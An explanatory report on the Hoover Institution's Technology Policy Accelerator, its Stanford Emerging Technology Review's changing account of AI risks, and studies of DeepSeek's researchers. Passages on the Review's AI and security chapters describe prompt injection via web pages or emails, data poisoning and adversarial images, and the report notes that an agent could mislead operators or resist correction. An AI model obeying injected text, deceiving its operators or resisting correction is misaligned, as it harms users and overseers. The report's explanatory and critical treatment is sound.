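# The Hoover Institution's Technology Policy Accelerator and its work on AI

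## What the accelerator is, who runs it and how it reaches policymakers

The Technology Policy Accelerator is a program of the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University. Its scholars study artificial intelligence, biotechnology, semiconductors, robotics, space and other fields, and explain their findings to American officials and business leaders. The political scientist Amy Zegart directs the accelerator. Hoover officially launched it on June 16, 2025, though much of the work began well before then. Hoover is more than a hundred years old and has a second office in Washington, DC. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, has been its director since 2020.

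Several Hoover programs publish on AI, and Hoover fellows write under their own names. The institution does not adopt their conclusions. For example, it stated that the working papers the accelerator's predecessor issued gave their authors' views, not the institution's. A proposal from a Hoover economist or lawyer is therefore not necessarily the accelerator's, and the accelerator's own proposals are not Hoover policy.

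A few terms recur in the work on AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) that anyone can download and run, although the developer may keep the training data private. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad; here they mainly concern sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or flaws before its developer releases it.

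### From working group to accelerator

The accelerator grew out of Hoover's Technology, Economics, and Governance Working Group, which Zegart and the economist John Taylor led. Hoover introduced the group in spring 2021 with a wide brief in which AI was one of many topics, alongside competition with China, the protection of citizens and companies in cyberspace, privacy, and disinformation on social media. From the start, Zegart and Taylor warned that heavy-handed regulation of large technology firms could slow American innovation, and they favored market-based policies at home and joint research among allies.

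The group also began to host officials. Some time after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it held discussions with Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House. The Hoover Institution reported that the group had committed to bringing Silicon Valley and the National Security Council together on technology questions. Neuberger has left government and is now a visiting fellow at the accelerator.

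On November 30, 2022, Rice announced a new publication, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The idea came out of the working group and earlier symposiums, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022). Rice explained that Hoover's fellows knew how to get ideas to policymakers but could not "tell you what's going on in nano-technology", whereas Stanford's engineers and scientists could. Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, agreed to bring in the professors, and she, Rice, Taylor and Zegart became the Review's faculty co-chairs.

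Hoover was using the accelerator's name in public by spring 2025, when it sent out the first issue of the accelerator's newsletter. The issue dealt mostly with the 2025 edition of the Review, but it also mentioned an interview that the accelerator had conducted the previous October with Simone D'Amico, a Stanford aerospace engineer. This suggests the name was in use by autumn 2024, unless Hoover applied it to the interview later. The accelerator formally launched in June 2025 at an event on the Stanford campus, where Zegart promised that it would hold quarterly gatherings and raise awkward questions, such as "Where is the herd likely to be wrong?"

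It is unclear whether Hoover renamed the working group or replaced it. Hoover did not mention the group when it announced the accelerator's launch. The group's old web address now opens the accelerator's page, which suggests a replacement. Yet in August 2026 the site's menu of research programs, visible on the *Tech Futures Lab* page, still listed the working group. Zegart has been part of both, but Taylor is not among the people now listed for the accelerator. Most likely, the accelerator absorbed the group and kept its interest in technology and security, with less attention to economics.

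The Hoover Institution now describes the accelerator's mission as helping government and business leaders understand emerging technology and its geopolitical implications so that they can seize opportunities, mitigate risks and "advance American interests and values". The accelerator therefore openly wants the United States to lead, though it doesn't side with a political party. In keeping with that aim, its scholars count falling behind China among the dangers of AI.

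### The people

Zegart studies intelligence agencies and made her name with work on missed warnings, which makes her a natural choice to run a program about technological surprise. *Spying Blind* (2007) examined how the CIA and the FBI failed before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022) examined how new technology affects espionage. Early in her career she worked for the consulting firm McKinsey, and she has served on the staff of the National Security Council.

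Herbert Lin, her closest colleague on the Review, is its director and editor-in-chief. He trained as a physicist and works on cyber policy. He was on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee in the late 1980s, then directed studies of computing policy at the National Research Council until 2014. Martin Giles, a policy fellow, was the Review's managing editor in spring 2025 and hosted its podcast.

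One of the newer arrivals is Nand Mulchandani, who was the CIA's first chief technology officer from 2022 to 2025 and previously acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Hoover Institution appointed him a visiting fellow for 2025–26 to work with the accelerator on defense innovation and preventing technological surprise, while he continued to advise the CIA. Neither Giles nor Mulchandani was on the accelerator's list of people in November 2026. Mulchandani was probably absent because his one-year appointment had ended.

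That list, on the Hoover Institution's *Technology Policy Accelerator* page, suggests that AI is only one part of the program. Max Lamparth, a research fellow, is the only Hoover fellow there whose stated focus is AI itself. He works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness, and how language models make ethical decisions. Most of the others work in other fields. Mark Horowitz designs chips, Allison Okamura builds robots, Steven Koonin works on energy, Drew Endy is a bioengineer, and D'Amico and Dan Berkenstock work on space. Russ Altman applies AI to medicine. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher, sits on the Review's faculty council but is not a Hoover fellow.

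The accelerator's political experience comes from visiting fellows, including Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and Maria Langan-Riekhof, who led the CIA's Red Cell, a unit tasked with challenging the agency's assumptions. The permanent staff is small. The Hoover Institution's staff biographies list four managers and assistants and four research assistants, and some of them split their time between the accelerator and another program that Zegart runs.

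### What the initiatives do

Hoover uses the accelerator as a common roof for projects of very different size and kind:

- The Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains ten technologies to policymakers in an annual report, drawing on more than 100 faculty from 40 departments and institutes.
- The Tech Futures Lab holds scenario exercises and wargames with researchers, investors, executives and officials. Its subject is strategic technological surprise: a technology development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response.
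- The Project for Accelerating Defense Tech Innovation connects startups with the Department of Defense so that new equipment reaches the military sooner.
- Bio-Strategies and Leadership, under Endy, tries to persuade American and allied leaders to treat biology as a strategic domain.
- Leadership for Responsible Space Policy studies how to govern space, and keep it usable, as more companies and countries operate there.
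- Tech Track II brings officials, technology executives and academics together in private to discuss national security.
- Nerds of the Roundtable is a monthly series of student-led conversations with fellows. It opened in September 2026 with Berkenstock on the Moon, and the Hoover Institution scheduled Lamparth for November on AI, trust and decision-making.

The accelerator's list of initiatives has changed since its launch, when Hoover promised projects on robotics and on open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public or commercially available information. In June 2026 Hoover still listed robotics as "coming soon". By October the accelerator's page no longer included robotics, and open-source intelligence was not listed as an initiative. The Tech Futures Lab had also been removed, only months after receiving a large grant. The lab still seems to be open, since one of the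 research assistants works with it, according to her staff biography.

### Partners at Stanford

The Review connects the accelerator to Stanford's School of Engineering, through Widom, and to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), a partner in the Review, where Zegart is an associate director and senior fellow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Amy Zegart* page also lists her posts at the accelerator and HAI.

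In April 2026 the accelerator and HAI jointly offered grants for research on AI and geopolitics. The Hoover Institution set the terms, which required each team to have at least one lead from a technical field and one from the humanities or social sciences. The grants had two tiers, up to $25,000 and up to $100,000, and covered one-year projects. Besides an academic publication, each team had to produce something for policymakers, such as a brief or an op-ed, with help from HAI's policy staff.

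Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026) reports that three teams won $100,000 each. Michael Tomz, a political scientist, and Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, are building an AI interviewer that works in Chinese and English. Surveys regularly find far more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States but don't show why, and an interviewer that adapts its questions to each answer may help explain the difference. Tomz and Yang will also ask people whether they prefer open or closed models, which experts debate a good deal but the public has had little chance to weigh in on.

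Communication scholar Jennifer Pan and computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo have a project on AI agents in politics. Interest groups can use agents to write public comments in bulk, and the agencies that receive the comments can use other agents to summarize them before an official decides anything. Because models from different countries handle politically sensitive material differently, Pan and Koyejo will use closed US–China trade dockets to test how a model's origin affects what a team of agents writes, and how much of that effect remains in the summary.

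The remaining grant went to Zegart and Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace engineer who is a senior fellow at HAI and affiliated with the accelerator. They plan to build AI agents that search satellite images, documents and online media in several languages for signs of undeclared nuclear facilities or illicit purchases. The project suits Zegart's expertise in intelligence, but she also directs one of the two funding bodies, and neither Hoover nor HAI named the judges when announcing the awards. According to the Hoover Institution, all three projects run until July 31, 2027, so it is too early to know how useful they will be to policymakers.

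### Money and outside interests

The accelerator's best-documented funding is a $2.5 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation, a large private charity in California, which Hoover announced in February 2026. The money pays to create the Tech Futures Lab, led by Zegart and Lin, and also supports Tech Track II. In the announcement, Zegart complained that discussion of technology risk too often relies on "fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture", and said the lab would develop indicators of coming surprises and steps to reduce the risks. Hoover gave no figure for the accelerator's total budget, so the grant's share of it is unknown.

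The program has other ties to business figures. The Review's advisory board includes former Google head Eric Schmidt, technology investor Mary Meeker, and Thomas Siebel, who founded the AI software company C3.ai. Horowitz and Okamura hold Hoover fellowships named after Siebel.

Zegart sits on the boards of the Council on Foreign Relations, the investment group Capital Group's American Funds, and Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, whose products include military drones. She discloses all three positions in her biographies, including the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Amy Zegart* page. The Council is the accelerator's partner in events and a podcast, which is harmless enough. The Kratos seat matters more, because Kratos sells to the Pentagon and the accelerator makes recommendations on how the Pentagon should buy. Nothing in the accelerator's public record connects the seat to any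 particular recommendation, but a director who sits on a defense contractor's board has an interest in the subject, and readers of the accelerator's defense proposals should know about it.

### Channels to government

The accelerator reaches policymakers most directly through briefings. In late February 2025, Zegart, Rice, Lin, Okamura and other contributors took the new edition of the Review to Washington. Senators Todd Young of Indiana and John Hickenlooper of Colorado spoke with them in public about its use to policymakers. The scholars also met members of Congress, White House staff from the National Security Council and the science office, and people at the State Department, and they briefed the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. On January 28, 2026, they presented the next edition in the US Capitol. Hoover's published program for that event listed Senators Dave McCormick,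 a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. These visits show good access to both parties. In reporting them, Hoover did not cite a bill, budget line or official decision that resulted.

Podcasts and videos reach a broader public. In early 2025 the Review and the Council on Foreign Relations produced a limited series, *The Interconnect*, in which Giles paired scientists with people from industry or foreign policy. Okamura, for instance, discussed robots and AI with Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Horowitz discussed chips with the Council's chief technologist. Such programs may well inform policymakers' aides, but no effect on policy is on record, and one would be hard to document.

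Tech Track II, by contrast, involves fewer people and has no audience. The conversations are unclassified and off the record, under rules that the Hoover Institution says are meant to encourage candor. Zegart co-chairs the meetings with H. R. McMaster, a retired general who was national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. At the 2022 meeting, General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then chief of staff of the Air Force, argued for such contacts by estimating that about 80 percent of the research and development that drives technology takes place outside the Defense Department.

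The symposium of December 2–3, 2025 drew 50 senior leaders. According to the Hoover Institution, they discussed the risks of leaving frontier AI development almost entirely to private companies, public institutions' trouble keeping up, and universities' difficulty getting enough computing power and talent. Hoover reported that participants formed closer relationships, but it did not report any decisions. Participants can speak frankly because the talks are private, but outsiders therefore can't trace what the talks lead to, so the lack of a recorded effect is only weak evidence about whether they had one.

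Zegart also directs Hoover's Oster National Security Affairs Fellows program, which brings serving military officers and government officials to the institution for a year. The program is separate from the accelerator, though the two share a director and some staff. Fellows return to government with whatever they have learned about technology, which could plausibly influence policy in the long run, but there is no documented case of it changing a decision. Some of the accelerator's scholars reach policymakers more formally, by serving on advisory bodies. Endy, for example, serves on a subcommittee that advises the Department of Energy on its Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science.

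Congressional testimony is the best-documented way the accelerator's scholars reach policymakers. On February 28, 2023, well before the accelerator existed, Zegart told the House Intelligence Committee in *Opening Statement for the Record* (2023) that the intelligence agencies faced unprecedented challenges in a technological age. Endy's case, which concerns biotechnology, is a better example of an accelerator scholar's effect on legislation.

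Endy testified to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee on June 5, 2025, eleven days before the accelerator's launch. His argument turned on a distinction between kinds of competition. In some races a latecomer can catch up, as a new chain of coffee shops can. In others an early lead keeps growing, and Endy thought that parts of biotechnology were of this sort because biologists make many of their best tools out of biology: better enzymes help to build better DNA, which helps to build better enzymes. Congress should therefore put public money into basic science and tools before applications. Endy (2025), in *Funding Biotechnology's Foundations to Fuel Private Sector Innovations*, made five requests. The first was a Bio-Measurement Laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, to set standards that the rest of the world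 would adopt. Endy also wanted:

- Department of Energy centers to improve the tools and methods of biotechnology
- laboratories at the same department to build the world's leading AI models for biology
- a National Science Foundation that concentrates on foundational research
- a biotechnology coordination office close to the president

He spoke for himself, as a note on the first page of the testimony states. Another note discloses that his wife runs a biotechnology company. The accelerator still featured the testimony prominently in its next newsletter, where the Hoover Institution presented it as advice to Congress from one of its senior fellows.

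In February 2025 Endy first proposed the laboratory to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. That November the commission recommended a "Bio-Measurement Laboratory", the name Endy had used. In May 2026 Representatives April McClain Delaney, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the SCALE Biology Act, which would set up a research program at NIST for measurement in engineering biology. The House Science Committee approved the bill in July.

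The evidence that Endy influenced the commission's recommendation is fairly strong, given the testimony and the shared name, but the evidence that he influenced the bill is thin. *Rep. McClain Delaney Announces New Bipartisan Bill to Advance U.S. Leadership* (2026), the announcement from Rep. April McClain Delaney's office, mentions neither Endy nor Hoover. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a different body, had made a similar proposal of its own and counts the bill as an implementation of that proposal. The bill also calls for a research program, which is less than the full laboratory Endy had in mind.

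The bill had still not become law when Endy returned to Congress on July 21, 2026, this time before a Senate subcommittee with authority over NIST. In *Measures for Victory* (Endy, 2026), he told the senators that the commission and the House sponsors had agreed with him, that the laboratory still did not exist, and that he was asking for the third time.

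## The Stanford Emerging Technology Review and its account of AI

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review contains the accelerator's fullest introduction to AI for officials, a chapter that contributors revise for each edition. The three editions came out in November 2023, early 2025 and January 2026, and comparing them shows which dangers the contributors have come to stress and which they have dropped.

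### How the Review is made

Rice, Widom and Zegart co-chaired the 2026 edition without Taylor, and Lin and Giles edited it. According to the co-chairs' *Foreword* (2026), tenured professors lead the review of each field and give seminars on it to the other contributors, invited discussants and the advisory board. More than a dozen postdoctoral scholars and undergraduates interview faculty across the university and draft background material. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's website lists Fei-Fei Li, whose research includes computer vision and AI for health care, as the faculty adviser for AI.

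Each of the ten chapters covers one field: AI, biotechnology, cryptography and computer security, energy, materials, neuroscience, quantum technologies, robotics, semiconductors and space. The list is fairly stable. Nuclear technologies had a chapter in 2023, lasers replaced them in 2025, and quantum technologies replaced lasers in 2026. Every chapter covers the basics, recent developments, the outlook and policy issues, in that order.

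Two further chapters span the fields. Lin writes the one on common themes, which now lists fifteen. One theme is that countries rarely keep a monopoly on a technology for long. Another is "frontier bias", the habit of focusing on the newest technology and overlooking good uses of older ones. The last chapter sorts applications by policy area: economic growth, national security, environment and energy, health, and civil society.

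The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) favors breadth over depth, and in the executive summary its editors ask readers to treat it as an introductory course. They also stress that a scientific advance is only part of an innovation, using the printing press as an example. Gutenberg invented it in 1452, but more than 150 years passed before the Dutch made newspapers profitable by using less paper.

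The co-chairs also decided against making policy recommendations, because policymakers in Washington already get plenty and forget most of them. Contributors can still advocate under their own names. The AI chapter largely keeps to this rule. On export controls, for instance, it describes the choice between restraining rivals and speeding up American innovation without picking one. The rule is looser elsewhere in the Review, which is neutral about particular bills but not about national goals. The biotechnology contributors call for "swift and ambitious actions" to keep up with China, and much of the foreword appeals for federal spending on basic research.

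### The 2026 chapter on AI

The contributors finished the AI chapter in September 2025. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins with three takeaways:

- AI is a foundational technology that speeds up other sciences and could change societies as much as electricity or the internet did.
- Even the most advanced models fail, and are open to cyberattack, in ways that are unpredictable, hard to fix and not widely appreciated.
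- Nations are competing to shape the global rules for AI, so large computing resources, compatible systems and international agreements bring political influence.

After explaining how developers train models, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists seven limitations and risks of AI. Four arise from how models learn. AI systems generally can't explain how they reached a conclusion, which matters most in fields such as medicine. They reproduce the biases of their training data, so a face-recognition system trained mainly on one ethnic group may perform poorly on others. They can disclose personal information that developers collected from the internet without careful filtering. They also hallucinate, which means they produce plausible falsehoods. In September 2024, a Stanford professor asked a model to list ten of her publications, and five of those it listed did not exist. When she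 pointed out errors, the model made up two more.

The other three risks have more to do with people. An attacker can make a model classify a stop sign as a yield sign by changing a few pixels in the picture, too slightly for anyone to see. Deepfakes, realistic but fake audio or video, can mislead courts and voters. The contributors corrected an earlier worry about them, reporting that deepfakes disrupted the 2024 US elections less than many people had feared and that cruder fakes were more common. The last risk is overtrust. In one study, developers who used AI coding assistants wrote less secure code than others did, yet believed it was more secure.

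This list is sensible for someone buying an AI system for a hospital or an agency. It is less useful to an official who wants to know what harm the most capable models could do, because it leaves out their use in making biological weapons or breaking into networks. Other chapters cover some of these risks.

The contributors are most doubtful about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Their first concern is memory, because a model can handle only a certain amount of text at once. This limit, called the context length, is measured in tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). It has grown dramatically, but the contributors judged it still too small for many tasks with several steps, especially those that continue across sessions. For example, an agent might forget when it had scheduled a meeting.

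An agent with enough memory may still be unreliable in three ways. Its goal may drift toward something less relevant than the original objective. It may fall into an infinite loop, repeating the same action or line of reasoning without making progress. Or it may exhaust its computing power or memory by retrying too often or using a poor method.

Finally, most agents could not work smoothly with other agents or with outside software, though the contributors reported progress on this. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets an agent read files, run functions and fetch current data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since adopted it.

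All of these faults are real, but the contributors give no rates for them. A reader can't tell whether agents drift from their goals in one task in ten or one in a thousand, and whether an agency should use them depends largely on that rate.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) explains the security problem better. A language model can't reliably separate the data it is given from the commands it should follow. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it becomes more dangerous once a model can send messages or make payments. Developers can filter the inputs, but attackers can then target the filters, and the contributors found no defense that works across all tasks and types of attack. They suggest that anyone who hears a proposal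 to use machine learning to solve a problem should immediately ask what its makers have done about adversarial inputs. This is probably the Review's most practical advice on AI for a policymaker.

### Rules, jobs and the military

The 2026 AI chapter is mostly descriptive on regulation. It recounts how the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, issued another to remove restrictions on AI, and in summer 2025 published an action plan to speed up innovation. It notes as a difficulty that the administration was also proposing to cut research funding.

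Several states have gone further than the federal government. Colorado requires those who develop or deploy "high-risk" systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Texas prohibits AI systems for manipulating behavior, discriminating or deploying deepfakes. California has more than fifteen AI bills, including one that requires generative AI developers to disclose their training data. The contributors don't take sides between supporters, who think the states are usefully trying out different rules, and critics, who say the patchwork hampers business across state lines.

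The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, including predictive policing based solely on a person's profile, and sets requirements for high-risk systems and for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Thirteen independent experts, with input from nearly a thousand participants, then wrote a code of practice that gives developers a recognized way to meet some of those requirements. The contributors also see governments' attitudes changing. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain was about safety, whereas the 2025 summit in France put more weight on innovation and industrial adoption.

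An official can learn from this who requires what, but not which rules have worked. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went further. It said that agreement between rival powers to regulate basic AI research "may well be impossible", and that governments would find it easier to regulate particular applications, since health care, finance and law already have regulators. It also predicted strong opposition from researchers and companies to any mandatory rules, even those meant to prevent catastrophe. The 2026 chapter omits these judgments, which makes it more even-handed but less useful to someone deciding how to vote.

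The passage on jobs changed in the opposite direction. In 2025 the contributors wrote that "some researchers" expected AI to become part of more people's work or replace them within five to ten years; in 2026 they made the prediction themselves. They expect AI to harm routine office work more than physical work, and they report that some companies accept mediocre results from AI because it costs less than employees. Retraining won't help workers if there are no new jobs for them. But new technologies have not reduced the total number of jobs in the long run, and the contributors admit they don't know what new roles AI will create.

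The 2026 chapter covers military use in one paragraph. The Defense Department is spending billions of dollars to bring AI into its operations despite decades of institutional inertia, and senior officers fear falling behind Russia and China. The contributors to the longer 2025 discussion blamed slow adoption partly on a purchasing system designed to minimize risk. They also discussed whether AI belongs in nuclear command and control, and noted that the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. In 2026 nuclear command appears only in the foreword, where the co-chairs cite a possible AI-related disaster there as a reason for scientific cooperation with China.

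### Talent and public research

The contributors come closest to arguing a position of their own when they discuss talent. They believe the United States is losing the academic researchers its future in AI depends on. In 2022, about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, about 20 percent went to universities and less than 1 percent to government. Companies pay far more, decide faster and have the computing power. Britain and Canada are recruiting American researchers, China is offering scientists high salaries and generous research funds, and changes in US immigration policy have driven some leading researchers away.

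Universities have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would use endowment money to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million. Meta planned to buy 350,000 of the same chips that year, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. The co-chairs worry that research will follow commercial interests, and that people outside the leading companies will find it harder to study the weaknesses of AI models just as this work becomes more important.

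The public remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics and civil-society researchers shared access to computing power, data and AI tools. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, and the Trump administration has supported it. In the 2026 chapter, the contributors compare the $2.6 billion proposed for NAIRR over six years with the more than $27 billion that technology companies invested in AI in 2023. Spread evenly, the public money would come to about $430 million a year, roughly a sixtieth of what the companies invested that year.

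The $2.6 billion is also less certain than the 2026 chapter suggests, and is best treated as a proposal. The chapter says the CREATE AI Act of 2025 authorizes the money. The previous year's chapter traced the figure to a task force's January 2023 report and noted that the 2023 version of the bill did not mention funding levels.

The argument is strong on computing power but weaker on people. The PhD figures are shares, so they don't show whether universities are hiring fewer AI researchers or whether industry has taken most of the growth. A researcher who joins an American company is also not lost to the country. Independence is the better reason for concern, because someone who doesn't work for the firms that sell these models has to examine them. Stanford has an interest in federal research money, which is a reason to read its case with care, but that interest doesn't change the size of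 the gap in computing power.

### What changed between the editions

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed nine risks. The 2025 edition added a tenth, data poisoning, and the 2026 edition cut the list to seven.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Spoofing | Spoofing and data poisoning | One entry on attacks, with more in the computer security chapter |
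| Inputs unlike the training data | Listed as a risk | Listed as a risk | Not listed |
| Copyright | Listed as a risk | Listed as a risk | Moved to the policy issues |
| Existential risk | A takeaway and a section | A section | Neither |
| Third takeaway | Experts disagree about existential risk | Mandatory rules will meet stiff opposition | Nations compete over global rules |

Some of these changes are only tidying. Copyright fits well among the policy issues, since the courts will decide it. The contributors discuss attacks on models much more fully in the computer security chapter, where they report that altering one training image in ten thousand can cause lasting errors. Dropping the entry on unfamiliar inputs is harder to defend, because models become less reliable in situations unlike their training data, and officials who use AI in a war or an epidemic should expect such situations.

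The biggest change concerns existential risk. In 2023 the contributors reported the statement in which senior AI researchers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also gave the opposing view that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. By 2025 they had dropped the statement and added that no one had presented substantial evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) in current models. They removed the section on existential risk in 2026.

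The seven risks listed in 2026 include neither loss of human control nor deliberate deception by a model. The chapters on neighboring fields deal with misuse. The review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) describes an AI model, Evo 2, that can generate the genomes of viruses, some of which proved viable in the laboratory. It warns separately that malicious actors could create harmful organisms. The computer security contributors worry that outsiders will trick agents and that models will help hackers. Neither chapter discusses an AI system that escapes its operators' control, and the editors' summary of the fifteen common themes does not mention the subject either. Goal drift is the closest topic, but the review treats it as a fault that makes agents less useful.

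They give no reason for dropping the subject. They may have thought the debate about general intelligence had become unproductive, or simply followed governments, whose attention had moved from safety to competition. Neither reason would justify the omission. An agent can mislead its operators or resist correction without matching people at every intellectual task, and an introduction for policymakers should at least tell them, as the 2023 edition did in two paragraphs, that experts disagree about how serious this danger is.

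### A yearly guide to a fast-moving field

The AI chapter was about four months old when the 2026 edition came out and more than a year old by December 2026. Its passage on agents is the most out of date. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reported that by spring 2026, tools that write, run and debug code with minimal human intervention had matured and were making computational biology accessible to many more researchers. By the end of the year, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent can't do that if it regularly forgets its instructions, loses sight of its goal or gets stuck in a loop. This progress may not carry over fully to other kinds of work, because in software an agent can run its code to see whether it works. Still, a reader who relied on the chapter would badly underestimate what agents can do.

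The publishing schedule only partly explains the outdated material. The 2026 edition still uses GPT-4, a model from March 2023, as its main example of the cost of training. It calls the study of insecure code "recent", although the 2023 edition had already reported the same finding, citing a preprint from December 2022. The figures on PhDs are for people who graduated in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The editors can replace such material each year, as they did with the material on deepfakes.

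Because their subject moves quickly, the editors aim for each chapter to balance "timeliness and timelessness", covering recent news along with lasting knowledge of how a field works. Contributors supplement the book with briefings in Washington and courses of several days for congressional staff. Between May and September 2026, the Review also published new articles on its website about materials, neuroscience, semiconductors, quantum technology and cryptography.

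For much of the AI material this answer is good enough. A Senate aide who opened the Review in December 2026 could still learn what a model's weights are, how prompt injection works and why universities can't afford to train the largest models. The answer fails for agents, because what matters most to a policymaker is how much work agents can be trusted to do alone, and that judgment goes out of date. The editors could fix this with little effort by dating such judgments in the text and revising them online every few months.

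## Competition with China: chips, DeepSeek and US intelligence

American companies lead in designing advanced chips, but Taiwan makes most of the world's supply, and China claims Taiwan as its own. Washington therefore worries about losing its supply of chips and about strengthening China by selling it chips. Hoover scholars began studying the supply risk before the accelerator existed.

### Chips and Taiwan

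In July 2023, almost two years before the accelerator's launch, Hoover and the Asia Society, a New York nonprofit, published *Silicon Triangle*, a study of how the chip trade ties together the United States, Taiwan and China. Its editors, Larry Diamond and retired admiral James Ellis of Hoover and Orville Schell of the Asia Society, led a working group of economists, military strategists, regional experts and people from the chip industry for eighteen months.

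The editors called American dependence on Taiwan's chips "a considerable strategic and economic risk" and urged Washington to work with its allies to reduce it quickly, without giving up on Taiwan's autonomy. According to the Hoover Institution, the group looked for ways to strengthen both countries' economies and defenses while disrupting supply chains as little as possible. The concluding chapter stresses the recommendations that most of the group supported.

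These aims conflict, because the more chips the United States makes at home, the less it would lose if China seized Taiwan, and the weaker one of its reasons for defending the island becomes. For now the problem is mostly theoretical. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidizes new American factories, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review expects progress to take years, if not decades.

In the 2026 edition, the same contributors also say they think the effort to keep advanced technology from China limits what the country can do in the short term, but will probably push it to rely less on Western suppliers, which would reduce the West's leverage later. This judgment is more definite than what the Review's AI chapter offers, but they don't settle whether a few years' delay is worth losing that leverage.

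### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's o1. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, about $600 billion, in the largest one-day loss of any company in US history. Much of the alarm was about cost, because DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. That figure covered just the final training run, and outside experts put the true cost of computing closer to half a billion dollars.

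*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines DeepSeek's researchers. Emerson Johnston was then a master's student at Stanford, and Stanford HAI collaborated on the study. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited in DeepSeek's five main technical papers in OpenAlex, a research catalog that records authors' publications, citations and institutions. They found profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201, and used these records to reconstruct each person's moves between countries.

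More than half of the 201 researchers had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and all but four had been affiliated with one at some point. About a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution, most of them for just one year, and only 15 had an American affiliation in 2025. Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States can no longer assume the world's best researchers will want to come and stay. They recommended competing much harder for foreign talent and improving science and math teaching in American schools. In *China's AI Breakthrough*, a Hoover Institution conversation from July 2025, Zegart and the China scholar Elizabeth Economy also called for a national computing infrastructure for universities and closer partnerships with allies.

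In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update, which added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Researchers | 223 | 356 |
| With known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 | 80 |
| Five or more years in the US | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

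Johnston and Zegart now describe two problems: American institutions train researchers who then leave, and China produces many top researchers who never come to the United States. The evidence for the second problem is much better than for the first.

DeepSeek's staff is the wrong group for measuring how many researchers the United States keeps, because a Chinese company mostly hires people who live in China or are willing to move there. A Chinese student who earned a doctorate in California and stayed to work at Google would not appear in the sample. Zegart and Johnston could have found the same pattern even if nine in ten Chinese students with American doctorates had stayed. To measure retention, they would have to track where everyone who trained in the United States went next.

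The career records also look unreliable. The American institutions on the list include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a charity for infants and toddlers, all unlikely employers for people who build language models. Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, is listed as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although his known career has been in China. OpenAlex has most likely merged some researchers' records with those of other people of the same name. Merging would add foreign institutions and citations to a person's record, which may partly explain why the researchers with American ties seem to be the most accomplished. The records could also miss time abroad, since someone who took an American degree without publishing anything could look as if they had never left China. A mostly homegrown workforce is still plausible, but the findings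 about who returned to China are based on a few dozen people, some of whom may never have left.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with novices, but their evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's researchers had a lower median citation count than the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 (249 against 338), but they had published more papers. DeepSeek is clearly ahead on citations only when the study compares DeepSeek's 31 core authors with OpenAI's entire list, which isn't a fair comparison. The jump in citations by 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because it partly reflects the attention DeepSeek's own papers received.

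Even perfect career histories could not show why DeepSeek succeeded. Its researchers may have mattered more than its chips or methods, but studying only the researchers can't show whether they did.

### The case for and against export controls

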